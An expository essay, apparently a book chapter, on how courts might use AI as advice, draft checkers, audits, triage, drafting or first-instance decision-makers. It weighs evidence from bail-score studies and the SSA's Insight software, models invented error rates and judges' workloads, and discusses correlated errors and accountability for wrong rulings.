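When an AI system gives a second opinion, the judge works out the ruling and the AI looks for mistakes in it. This reverses the roles in an appeal, where a human judge checks an AI's ruling. Suppose the judge in the repair case thinks the driver owes 600 euros because the garage fitted the wrong part, while an AI that has read the same file arrives at 900. At least one of them is wrong, and what happens next depends on when the disagreement is discovered and who learns of it.

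The court could show the judge the AI's figure before the judge decides. That makes the figure advice rather than a second opinion, but it serves the same purpose. A judge who departs from the advice and turns out to be wrong is easy to blame, especially if the parties or a supervisor can see what the AI recommended.

Alternatively, software could check the judge's finished draft before the court issues it. If only the judge and their staff see any alerts, the judge can fix a mistake without embarrassment. But a judge who has spent two hours on a case may prefer to defend the draft, especially if a change would mean rewriting it.

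The court could also use AI to audit rulings it has already issued. Managers or researchers see where the AI's conclusions differ from the judge's, and the judge may hear about the differences months later or not at all. An audit cannot influence the ruling it examines, but judges who know their rulings are audited may start ruling the way they think the AI would.

| Design | Who sees the disagreement | Main pressure on the judge | Can it help the parties in that case? |
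|---|---|---|---|
| Advice beforehand | The judge, and sometimes the parties | To follow the advice and avoid blame | Yes |
| Check on a draft | The judge and staff | To defend work already done | Yes |
| Audit of issued rulings | Managers or researchers | To rule as the auditor expects | Only if the court reopens the case |

### A trial of bail advice in Wisconsin

The strongest evidence on advice comes from bail decisions. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home until trial, and many courts give the judge a statistical risk score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial of one such score in Dane County, Wisconsin.

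The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts about a person's age and criminal history. It rates the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail or release on a signature with no money down. Judges saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The analysis covers 1,891 cases, about 40% of the full trial.

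| | Judges without the score | Judges with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The score changed some decisions but did not make the judges stricter or more lenient overall. Following the score alone would have meant cash bail in about 36% of cases, so most disagreements were over people the judge wanted to release on a signature.

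It is hard to tell whether the changed decisions were better, because nobody can see how the people who faced cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature. Random assignment gets around this problem because both groups should contain about the same number of people who would misbehave if released that way.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature | 750 | 750 |
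| Released and misbehaved | 130 | 110 |
| Released and behaved | 620 | 640 |

Judges with the score made 20 fewer bad releases. They also released 20 more people who behaved. Since the groups with and without the score contain the same number of people who would behave if released, 20 fewer of them must have faced cash bail needlessly. That makes 40 fewer mistakes in total, and we can calculate this without knowing what anyone who faced cash bail would have done if released. The calculation assumes that people under arrest don't know whether the judge saw the score, because knowing might change their behaviour.

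In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges the score made no significant difference to their mistakes about missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. One possible reason is that the same judges handled cases with and without scores, and may have applied what they learned from the scores to the cases without them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, found hints that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, with little effect on racial differences.

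The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, so the data give only a range for how well it would have done. Even so, the score would clearly have required cash bail needlessly more often than the judges did. Whether that makes it worse overall depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. For missed court dates, the judges did clearly better only if a needless demand for cash counts at least 1.63 times as heavily as a mistaken release. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times.

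The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an LLM from Meta, and it too required cash bail needlessly more often than the judges did. That model is now well out of date, and it was given only a short list of facts.

### Judges who overrule the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, were much less flattering about judges. They studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The city's score recommended detention for about 16% of defendants and release for the rest. Judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

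The researchers compared each judge with a version of the score that released the same share of defendants. Equal release rates matter because a strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one by locking up more people. When the rates are equal, any difference in misconduct must come from which defendants are released, so it measures skill at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

They faced the same gap in the data as the Wisconsin researchers, since a detained defendant can't miss a court date. The city did not randomise the score, but its shift system assigned defendants to judges more or less by chance. Lenient judges therefore released many of the kinds of defendant whom strict judges detained. The researchers could use the change in misconduct from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if everyone below a given score had gone free. If they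 had ignored the chance assignment, the same data would have been consistent with any share of the judges, from 0% to 98%, doing worse than the score.

Overruling the score raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the score, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. But the other 10% beat the score, so a person and a machine together can do better than the machine alone.

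The good judges were no more experienced than the others and overruled the score about as often, in similar cases. They seem to have made better use of facts that the score left out. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement. They detained too many people from out of state and became harsher after hearing about a different defendant who had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

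The score did worse than the judges in Wisconsin and better than most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, but the two studies measured different things. In Wisconsin, much of the score's poor performance came from recommending cash bail too often, whereas Angelova and colleagues removed any difference in strictness before comparing the score with the judges. A score can rank people well by risk and still have a badly chosen threshold. The courts also used different tools, and judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn much that the score had missed.

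### When advice changes who gets the blame

Advice can change a judge's decision without adding any new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40%. This happened even when the predicted risk stayed the same, according to *Who decides?*, McKay's 2025 article about the research.

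The likely reason is that a judge who followed the official recommendation could put part of the blame on it if a released defendant committed a crime. The wish to avoid blame can also lead judges to detain more people. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The judges were probably protecting themselves from bad headlines, since the advice was no more accurate in election season.

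A court that wants honest disagreement should carefully consider who sees the AI's advice. Publishing the advice helps the parties challenge it, but also makes ignoring it riskier for a judge.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add evidence from outside these courts. One analysis pooled 22 studies and found that risk tools were associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the tools may not have caused these differences. In Virginia, a sentencing score influenced judges less over time, which is the opposite of what we would expect from automation bias.

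The review also notes that most of these tools use simple, decades-old statistical methods rather than modern machine learning. They use only a few recorded facts, such as age and past convictions. Judges may also notice remorse, tiredness or a gang tattoo, only some of which help predict risk. An LLM that reads the whole file would have much of this extra information, so judges may respond quite differently to its advice.

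### Checking drafts at the US Social Security Administration

The US Social Security Administration uses AI to check the text of rulings on disability benefits. Someone who is refused benefits can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works within the agency. The judge usually gives instructions to a staff writer, who drafts the decision for the judge to review. An unhappy claimant can then appeal to the agency's Appeals Council.

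*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agency's software, Insight, checks a draft for about 30 kinds of problem. Insight extracts the findings from the text and combines them with the agency's records. It can then flag a draft that contradicts itself or skips something policy requires. For example, if a draft cites a rule for people over a certain age, Insight can compare the rule's age limit with the claimant's date of birth.

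Insight flags possible mistakes in a decision but does not recommend who should win or how to fix a problem. At the hearing stage, the writer or judge looks at the flag and decides whether to change the draft before the decision goes to the claimant. At the appeal stage, analysts run Insight on the decision the judge issued, then advise the appeal judges whether to uphold it, change it or send it back.

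The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) reports the main results, which come from about 50,000 cases at the appeal stage.

| | Analysts using Insight | Analysts not using it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases that appeal judges or officers returned to the analyst over quality problems | 12.6% | 21.5% |

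Users also finished cases 4.7 days sooner on average. These results are encouraging, but analysts chose whether to use Insight, and more careful analysts may have been more likely to try it. Returned cases also reflect the quality of the analysts' work, not of the judges' rulings. A case returned to an analyst needs a better analysis, but a case sent back to the judge may require another hearing for the claimant.

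The agency had hoped that checking drafts would reduce the number of cases sent back to judges, but it did not collect the data to find out. It later told the auditors that Insight could not guarantee a reduction. By then it had spent over $3.4 million on the software. Three years later, Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy as limited. The agency could easily have run a randomised trial by switching Insight on for half of the drafts and counting how many cases in each half were sent back.

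A second internal study of two types of flag found that more than 86% were correct. In the auditors' survey, 219 of 274 users said the flags were accurate. Some users complained that the flags came too late, because Insight gave most of its feedback on a finished draft and a correction could mean rewriting part of it. Checking each finding as the writer enters it would avoid some of that rewriting.

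At first, the agency required writers to use Insight only when the claimant had won in full. That was a reasonable place to begin, because a claimant who has won has no reason to appeal, and the agency's random checks before payment covered only 1.6% of such decisions in 2014 and 2015. But an early check would matter even more for refusals, because a mistaken one can leave a disabled person without an income. The agency planned to extend the requirement to refusals.

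Insight was still in use in 2025, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025). Its greatest weakness is that it checks the written decision more than the facts of the case. It can spot a missing step, but if a judge misreads a medical report and then reasons consistently from that mistake, Insight may find nothing to flag in the draft.

The agency also audits decisions after they are issued. Glaze and colleagues describe colour-coded tables that show which errors are most common in each hearing office or court, and "focused reviews" of how particular judges handle evidence and policy. Nearly all the errors were accidental. Judges had developed shortcuts that usually, but not always, led to an acceptable result. The agency responded with training and clearer instructions, which probably help more than a warning about a single case when many judges use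 the same shortcut.

In one project, the appeals office built a model to predict which claimants would win but kept the predictions from the people deciding the cases, to avoid influencing them. It used the predictions only to move likely winners up the queue. A court could likewise keep a full AI second opinion from the judge, storing it and using it to choose which rulings to audit.

### China's search for similar cases

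AI can also compare a ruling with other judges' decisions. Ferrari and colleagues describe China's Same Type Case Reference system, in which software finds and analyses similar cases and drafts judgments. They link China's enthusiasm for court AI to its enormous caseload, pressure for uniform rulings and a wish to strengthen the courts' legitimacy.

Under 2020 guidance from China's Supreme People's Court, cases are similar if their basic facts, disputed issues and legal questions are alike. Judges must search for similar cases in some situations, such as when there is no settled rule or when a court president asks for a search. If they find one of the Court's official "guiding cases", they should normally follow it. Other rulings are only for reference. When a party relies on a guiding case, the judge must state in the written reasons whether the ruling follows it and why.

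Some Chinese courts have added software that warns judges when a draft ruling deviates from the usual result in similar cases, although officially AI only assists the judge. The software picks out features of a case, such as the amount stolen and whether the defendant confessed, and uses past rulings to predict the result. If similar thefts usually lead to 10 to 14 months in prison, a draft sentence of 24 months would trigger a warning. In some courts the warning also goes to a senior judge, who can ask for an explanation.

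Supporters argue that people in the same position should get the same result, and that warnings make bribery and favouritism harder to hide. This argument is serious outside China too. The National Academy of Social Insurance notes that individual US disability judges have granted anywhere from 10% to 90% of claims. Differences in their cases are unlikely to explain all of that gap.

Critics fear that judges will conform even when a case is different. The defendant may have stolen from a dying patient, or the software may have missed that the confession came only after the police found the goods. A judge whose superiors see every warning still has a good reason to choose 14 months and avoid a conversation with them. A deviation warning compares results, so a careless judge and one who noticed something important get the same warning. Insight's flags are safer in this respect because they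 mostly concern missing or contradictory steps, which a judge can fix without changing who wins.

Fewer warnings would not show that rulings had improved, because judges might be moving towards the average to avoid them. If so, the next version of the software would learn from those rulings and predict a narrower range. Sentences that used to fall within the range would then trigger warnings, and a mistake that most judges used to make could become the standard. This is close to the lock-in that Crootof feared, except that judges would be changing their own behaviour to match the software.

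A better approach would be for a second judge to read a sample of the flagged drafts without knowing about the warnings. If that judge usually agrees with the unusual result, the warnings mostly penalize good judgment. Courts could also show the warning only to the judge who wrote the draft and ask for a sentence on what makes the case different. The judge would still have to think about the difference, but would have less to fear from explaining it.

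### Is a second opinion the safest way to use AI?

The usual argument for AI second opinions is that they can do little harm because a human has already decided. If the software fails or the judge ignores it, the parties get the ruling they would have got anyway, which is an advantage over having AI rule first.

But this safety takes time, because a second opinion adds to the judge's work, while triage, drafting and AI first instance take over some of it. Suppose judges make 1,000 rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and the AI flags 150, of which 60 are wrong. If each flag takes half an hour to consider, the judges spend 75 extra hours. If they correct 40 of the wrong rulings and mistakenly change 10 of the right ones, the number of wrong rulings falls from 100 to 70. Each net correction therefore takes two and a half hours, more than the two hours a judge needs to decide the repair case from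 scratch.

The time a judge spends checking the AI's flags is worthwhile when someone could lose their home, but not in most 900-euro disputes, where those hours could go to people still waiting for a ruling. The court could save time by showing the judge only flags that point to something specific, such as "the garage's message of 3 May admits the fault". A general flag such as "similar drivers usually pay 900 euros" gives the judge nothing to check.

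The AI must also make its mistakes in different cases from the judge. In the car accident experiment, GPT-4o shared a common mistake with the federal judges, so its second opinion would often have made them surer of a wrong answer. A model trained on a court's past rulings is especially likely to share its judges' habits. Courts should therefore choose a model for the judges' mistakes it catches, even if another model has a higher overall score.

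A judge who rules before seeing the AI's opinion may still decide carelessly, because the judge may come to rely on the software to catch mistakes. An audit whose results the judge doesn't see case by case partly avoids this problem, because the judge can't treat the absence of a flag as approval.

The bail research also raises doubts about always giving the human the last word. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied made worse decisions when they overruled the score, and a court that uses AI only as a second opinion will keep making mistakes of that kind. The best judges improved on the score when they overruled it, so the researchers suggest that the right amount of freedom may depend on the judge. A bail court might be able to identify those judges by tracking what happens after defendants are released. A small claims court has no such outcomes to track, so it would need expert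 panels to review the cases in which the judge rejected the AI's view.

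## Which arrangement makes fewer mistakes, and which is faster?

No court has tried all of these arrangements on the same cases, so a side-by-side comparison has to use made-up numbers. In this example, a court receives 10,000 small claims a year, each with two possible outcomes, one of them right. A judge who holds a full hearing spends two hours on each case and gets 10% of cases wrong. An AI system that decides from the file gets 12% wrong and uses none of a judge's time. These numbers show how each arrangement trades mistakes against judges' hours, and which inputs matter most.

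Let *N* be the number of cases, *h* the judge's error rate and *e* the AI's. Judges working alone get *N*·*h* = 1,000 cases wrong and need 20,000 hours. AI working alone, with no review or appeal, gets *N*·*e* = 1,200 wrong.

### Triage, sign-off and appeal

Suppose triage sends 6,000 cases to a short track, where a judge spends half an hour on each, and 4,000 to a full hearing. The software misroutes 300 of the short-track cases, and judges get 30% of those wrong. The error rate everywhere else is 10%. The number of wrong rulings is

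300 × 0.3 + 9,700 × 0.1 = 1,060,

and the judges spend 3,000 hours on the short track and 8,000 on hearings. Triage therefore saves 9,000 hours at the price of 60 more mistakes. That is a generous estimate, because it assumes that half an hour is as good as two for the other 5,700 short-track cases. If the whole short track had the 15% error rate used in the earlier routing example, 1,300 rulings would be wrong.

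In draft and sign-off, let *c* be the share of bad drafts the judge catches and corrects, and *f* the share of good drafts the judge spoils by changing the result. The number of wrong rulings is

*N*[*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*].

Suppose the AI writes 10,000 drafts and 1,200 are wrong. A judge who catches 50% of the bad drafts and spoils 2% of the good ones leaves 600 + 176 = 776 wrong. A judge who catches 10% and spoils 1% leaves 1,080 + 88 = 1,168 wrong. At half an hour per draft, either review takes 5,000 hours, so the court can't tell from its timesheets which kind it is getting. The weaker review reduces the number of wrong drafts by only 32, or one for every 156 hours of work.

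Half an hour may not be enough for the better review. In the repair case, a careful judge needed 94 minutes with one AI draft. At that pace, 10,000 drafts would take about 15,700 hours.

When AI decides first, the result depends on who appeals. Let *a* be the share of wronged losers who appeal and *b* the share of rightly beaten losers who do. If the appeal is a full two-hour hearing de novo, the number of wrong rulings is

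*N*[*e*(1 − *a*) + *e*·*a*·*h* + (1 − *e*)·*b*·*h*].

The three terms are the mistakes nobody appeals, the mistakes the appeal judge repeats, and the correct rulings the appeal judge overturns. If 40% of the people who wrongly lost and 5% of those who rightly lost appeal, there are 720 + 48 + 44 = 812 wrong rulings, and the 920 appeals take 1,840 hours. If only 10% of the people who wrongly lost appeal, there are 1,136 wrong rulings and the appeals take 1,120 hours.

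A deferential appeal is quicker than de novo review. Suppose it takes one hour, corrects 60% of the mistaken rulings that reach it and reverses 2% of the sound ones. At the higher appeal rates, about 921 rulings end up wrong and the judges spend 920 hours on appeals. De novo review leaves 109 fewer mistakes but takes 920 more hours, or about eight and a half extra hours for each mistake removed.

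The comparison so far gives AI first instance an advantage, because it is the only arrangement with an appeal. People can appeal against human judges too. If they did so at the same rates, and another judge heard each appeal afresh, judges working without AI would leave 685 cases wrong in 21,700 hours. The better version of sign-off would leave 543 wrong in about 6,500 hours, and the weaker version 792 in about 6,800. The weaker version would be about as accurate as AI first instance but take nearly 5,000 more hours, most of them spent on review that achieves very little.

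### When the judge and the AI make the same mistakes

For a second opinion, suppose a judge and an AI system each decide all 10,000 cases separately. When they disagree, another judge rehears the case and that ruling stands. When they agree on the wrong answer, nobody notices. Let *s* be the share of the judge's mistakes that the AI also makes. They disagree in a share *d* = *h* + *e* − 2*hs* of cases, and the number of wrong rulings is

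*N*(*hs* + *dh*).

If the AI's and the judge's errors are independent, the AI is wrong in 12% of the cases the judge gets wrong, the same rate as in other cases. Both are therefore wrong in 120 cases. The second judge rehears the 1,960 cases where they disagree and gets 196 wrong. That makes 316 wrong rulings, fewer than in any other arrangement, but the rehearings bring the total time to 23,920 hours.

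Now suppose that the AI is just as accurate overall but also makes 60% of the judge's mistakes. Both are wrong in 600 cases. They disagree in another 1,000, and the second judge gets 100 of those wrong. In total, 700 cases are decided wrongly, and the work takes 22,000 hours. The agreement rate between the judge and the AI rises from 80% to 90%, which a court could easily mistake for an improvement.

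Even 700 may be too low, because cases where a judge and an AI disagree are probably harder than average. If the second judge gets 30% of them wrong, the total rises to 900.

The same overlap would weaken an appeal from the AI. The judge would also make half of the AI's 1,200 mistakes, so 240 of the 480 wronged people who appeal would lose again. De novo review would leave about 980 wrong rulings instead of 812, only slightly fewer than judges would make working alone. Under draft and sign-off, a judge who shares half of the AI's mistakes could not be expected to catch more than half of the bad drafts even in a full hearing, so the 50% catch rate would be about the best possible.

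Correlated errors are well known in other fields. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue that before a hospital uses an AI as a second reader, it should check whether the AI fails on the same patients as its doctors. They cite a classic software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together much more often than expected by chance. They also cite a comparison on 2,133 medical cases, in which doctors and LLMs together made more varied errors than LLMs alone.

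In another study they cite, which sampled 58 cases, an LLM's answer included all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the doctor, and 3% when it answered first. A court that wants an independent opinion from an AI should therefore not show it the judge's draft.

Letting a second AI settle disagreements would be cheaper, but models also make the same mistakes as one another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

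Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. It also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. The 60% in the court example is a separate figure for how often an AI repeats a judge's mistakes.

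### From hours to waiting

To turn hours into waiting time, suppose the court has 12,000 judge-hours a year. The last two columns show how much of that time each arrangement needs for 10,000 claims and for 20,000.

| Arrangement | Wrong rulings per 10,000 | Judge-hours per 10,000 | Share of capacity | Share if claims double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 1,000 | 20,000 | 167% | 333% |
| Triage | 1,060 | 11,000 | 92% | 183% |
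| Sign-off, 50% of bad drafts caught | 776 | 5,000 | 42% | 83% |
| Sign-off, 10% of bad drafts caught | 1,168 | 5,000 | 42% | 83% |
| AI first, de novo appeal, 40% of the wronged appeal | 812 | 1,840 | 15% | 31% |
| AI first, de novo appeal, 10% of the wronged appeal | 1,136 | 1,120 | 9% | 19% |
| AI first, deferential appeal, 40% of the wronged appeal | 921 | 920 | 8% | 15% |
| Second opinion, independent errors | 316 | 23,920 | 199% | 399% |
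| Second opinion, AI makes 60% of the judge's mistakes | 700 | 22,000 | 183% | 367% |

Judges working alone can decide 6,000 of the 10,000 cases each year, so the queue grows by 4,000 a year. After three years, 12,000 people are waiting, and anyone who files a new claim faces a two-year wait. The second opinion is the most accurate arrangement but the slowest. If errors are independent, the court would finish about 5,000 cases a year and get about 160 of them wrong, but the queue would grow by nearly 5,000 a year.

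Triage fits within the court's capacity, but only just. Claims arrive unevenly, so a queue can form even when the court has enough hours on average. In the simplest queueing model for a single judge, the average wait is *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) times the average length of a case, where *ρ* is the share of the judge's time spent on cases. The average wait is therefore 11 times the average length of a case at 92% of capacity, but only 0.7 times at 42%.

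A case under triage takes 1.1 hours on average, so 11 times that is about 12 hours of a judge's time, or a few working days. Random bunching therefore can't explain waits of many months. Those come from larger shocks, which a nearly full court recovers from very slowly. Triage leaves 1,000 spare hours a year, so if a debt collector filed 1,000 extra claims at once, the court would need more than a year to clear them, compared with about a month under sign-off.

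If claims rose by 11% and stayed at that level, triage would need 12,210 hours, which is over the limit, and the queue would keep growing. Such a rise is realistic. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) reports that people and businesses in England and Wales filed 571,250 claims from April to June 2026, 11% more than a year earlier and the most in any quarter since 2009. The median small claim took 41 weeks to reach trial.

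None of these figures includes the time the parties need, such as the driver's 30 days to answer the garage. That time is the same in every arrangement.

### What if the number of claims doubles?

Briggs gives no figure for the "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims he expects, so doubling the number of claims is only a test. He argues that an AI system can draft a claim in seconds, while court staff and judges take far longer just to read it. Ten years ago the civil courts in England and Wales made a surplus of about £100 million a year, which might have paid for more judges. The pandemic wiped out that surplus, and Briggs doubts that taxpayers will pay instead while the criminal courts have such a backlog. He also rules out raising court fees to keep claims down.

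The example supports his view that modest help for judges would not be enough. Judges working alone need 40,000 hours to decide 20,000 claims. Even if AI raised their output by the 6.3% that Mehmood and colleagues estimated for the median district in Pakistan, they would need about 37,600 hours. Triage would need 22,000. Only sign-off and AI first instance would fit within 12,000 hours, and sign-off would use 83% of them.

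A court where AI decides claims first can keep up only if appeals don't surge too. If 80% of the parties who wrongly lost and 30% of those who rightly lost appealed, 20,000 claims would produce 7,200 appeals, which would take 14,400 hours. The court would make fewer mistakes, 1,200 instead of 1,624, but its queue would grow again.

There is some evidence so far that claims by people without lawyers have surged, but not that the total has doubled. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) studied about 2.8 million US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share of cases brought by people without lawyers rose from 11.33% to 16.94%. The average number of such cases per quarter grew by 54.7%, but the total grew by only 2.9%, because these cases started from a small base and filings by lawyers fell slightly.

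However, the number of cases can understate the extra work. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, counted docket entries, which are a court's records of each motion, response, order and hearing. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases in their first 180 days were generating 158% more entries per court than the average before LLMs became widely available. The cases weren't ending any sooner. In the example, that would mean more hours per case as well as more cases.

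Neither study can show that AI caused these changes, because everyone gained access to it at about the same time. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state courts, which are cheaper and simpler to use than federal ones. It is hard to tell how many claims AI has written. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined in Santa Clara, California. It also reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of complaints, depending on its settings.

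The record in England and Wales only weakly supports Briggs's forecast. The Ministry of Justice thinks claims over parking on private land probably drove the increase in claims. Trials also fell 10% to 12,000 in the same quarter, even though defended claims rose 15% to 82,000, according to Law Gazette. A court that wants to predict its judges' workload should therefore track how many claims are defended as well as how many are filed.

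### Which inputs has anyone measured?

Nobody knows *h*, the share of disputes that human judges get wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that research on judges is far from giving a direct estimate of it.

Worledge and colleagues audited 188 Los Angeles debt cases in which the court had ruled for a debt buyer by default. They found that the court should have refused 4% of the claims and reduced the award in another 10%. Court attorneys spent only about four minutes on each case, so a full hearing might produce fewer mistakes. The audit checked fixed legal requirements, which is easier than deciding a disputed fact, such as whether a garage fitted the wrong part.

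The evidence on *e* is just as patchy. GPT-5 made no errors, by the study's definition, in Posner and Saran's car accident experiment, while older models failed the Polish exam. Neither result gives an error rate for a court's ordinary disputes.

To evaluate sign-off, a court would need to know how often judges catch wrong drafts and how often they accept right ones. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reviewed the AI rules and guidance for New York's courts and concluded that the evidence needed to judge how well people review legal AI does not exist. In place of that evidence, the rules tell people to check carefully. Reading a draft doesn't reveal what the AI left out, so the catch rate *c* could be high for invented citations and close to zero for missing evidence, and a single average would hide the difference.

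In a trial by Worledge and colleagues, law students who checked default judgments with AI help were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that students without AI had avoided. This is encouraging for *c*, but the AI linked each recommendation to quotes from the file, and the students had up to ten minutes per case. Amoei and colleagues cite a less encouraging trial, in which wrong AI recommendations cut doctors' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points despite the doctors' 20 hours of training in using AI.

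The appeal rates *a* and *b* are hard to measure because a court would have to know which losers were in the right. Statistics on undefended claims are a rough guide, and they suggest that many wronged losers might not appeal. In England and Wales, 94% of county court judgments in that record quarter were default judgments, usually because the defendant hadn't responded. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. Most of these defendants may well owe the money, but if only 6% of wronged losers appealed against the AI, about 1,179 rulings would be wrong, nearly as many as with no appeals.

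As far as Amoei and colleagues know, no hospital that uses AI has published figures on how often the AI and its doctors are wrong on the same cases. They propose an audit that compares how often both are wrong with how often that would happen by chance, and suggest 1.2 times the chance rate as a possible limit. The audit needs a lot of data. With the error rates in their invented example, a doctor and an AI whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits of 20,000.

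A court would need far fewer cases to learn roughly how often the AI shares the judge's mistakes. Among 1,000 disputes, both would be wrong in about 12 if their errors were independent, but in about 60 if the AI repeated 60% of the judge's mistakes. A panel would have to decide the right answer in all 1,000 disputes, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss the shared mistakes.

### Which inputs change the ranking?

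The AI's own error rate matters most. If it were 20%, even the better version of sign-off would leave 1,160 cases wrong, and AI first instance with de novo appeals at the higher appeal rates would leave 1,320. Judges working alone would be more accurate than either, though still too slow.

If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, it would make 500 mistakes without any review. The weaker kind of sign-off would raise that to 545, because the judges would introduce mistakes into 95 correct drafts and fix only 50 wrong ones. The court would pay for 5,000 hours of work that made its rulings worse. A de novo appeal would still help, cutting mistakes to 368 at the higher appeal rates, because most parties who had correctly lost would not appeal.

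At the original 12%, sign-off is more accurate than judges working alone only if the judge catches at least 31% of bad drafts, assuming the judge spoils 2% of good ones. AI first instance with a de novo appeal is more accurate than judges alone only if at least 23% of the parties who wrongly lost appeal. Both thresholds are higher if human rulings can also be appealed. Nobody has measured either rate in a court, so we can't say which of these two arrangements is more accurate, or whether either is more accurate than judges working alone.

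The ranking by speed is much more certain. AI first instance uses less of judges' time than sign-off unless more than a quarter of losers appeal. A second opinion always takes longer than judges working alone. Both conclusions hold if the error rates change by a few percentage points.

### Who is left with the wrong ruling?

Two arrangements with the same number of mistakes can harm different people. When AI decides first and 40% of the people it wrongs appeal, 720 of the 812 remaining mistakes affect people who never appealed. Many of them will have had too little at stake to appeal, as in Shavell's model, or won't have known about the ruling.

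Under triage, the 60 extra mistakes all occur among the 300 people whose cases the software misrouted. These people have a 30% risk of a wrong ruling, compared with 10% for everyone else.

Sign-off is riskiest for people whose best evidence is missing from the draft. With a second opinion and a 60% overlap, the judge and the AI agree on 600 of the 700 wrong rulings. The people who lose those cases may find it especially hard to persuade anyone that something went wrong.

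When judges work alone, both delays and wrong rulings harm people. Each year 4,000 more people join the queue, and some are owed money they need now. A garage can probably wait two years for 900 euros, but a tenant waiting to get a deposit back may not be able to rent another flat without it.

Helping wronged people appeal takes less time per mistake removed than any other change in the example. Raising their appeal rate from 10% to 40% removes 324 mistakes for 720 extra hours, or just over two hours each. But if the same help also raised the appeal rate of people who rightly lost from 5% to 15%, each mistake removed would take more than ten hours. The court would do better to give that help to people who probably have a good case, such as those whose evidence is missing from the AI's ruling.

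## Who answers for a wrong decision?

Suppose a court orders the driver to pay the full 900 euros, although the garage admitted in a message of 3 May that it had fitted the wrong part and the right sum was 600. The driver may want four things. The first is an explanation of why the message didn't count. The second is correction, which would get the extra 300 euros back. The third is compensation for losses that correction doesn't cover, such as interest on a loan or unpaid days off work. The fourth is discipline for whoever was at fault.

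People call all of these "accountability", but a court can provide one without the others.

| Arrangement | Who gives reasons | Who can correct the ruling | Who compensates the driver | Who could face discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully human | The judge | An appeal judge | Usually nobody | The judge, for misconduct |
| Triage | The judge, but often nobody explains the track | An appeal judge, who may never see the missing evidence | Usually nobody | The judge, or the official who set the threshold |
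| Draft and sign-off | The judge, in the AI's words | The judge before signing, then an appeal judge | Usually nobody | The judge |
| AI first instance | The AI, with nobody to question about them | A human judge, if the driver appeals | Nobody, unless the state agrees to pay | The officials who approved the system |
| AI second opinion | The judge, but nobody explains a missing flag | The judge before issuing the ruling, then an appeal judge | Usually nobody | The judge |

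The third and fourth columns differ because an appeal court can undo a mistake without deciding whose fault it was. Disciplinary bodies tend to leave honest legal mistakes to the appeal courts and deal only with misconduct. A judge who overlooks one message will therefore rarely face a disciplinary body, with or without AI.

The gap in accountability is largest when an AI system decides cases at first instance, because no judge has made the mistake. The officials who chose the system, tested it and set the rules for appeals are the natural people to hold responsible. The government can also pay compensation from public funds, as Michigan did for its automated fraud findings, though that took years of litigation.

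The company that supplied the AI is not in the table. The driver has no contract with the company and would have to show that the software caused the loss, even though a judge signed the ruling or the court chose to let it stand. The court could use its own contract with the company to demand a tested error rate and a refund if the system falls short.

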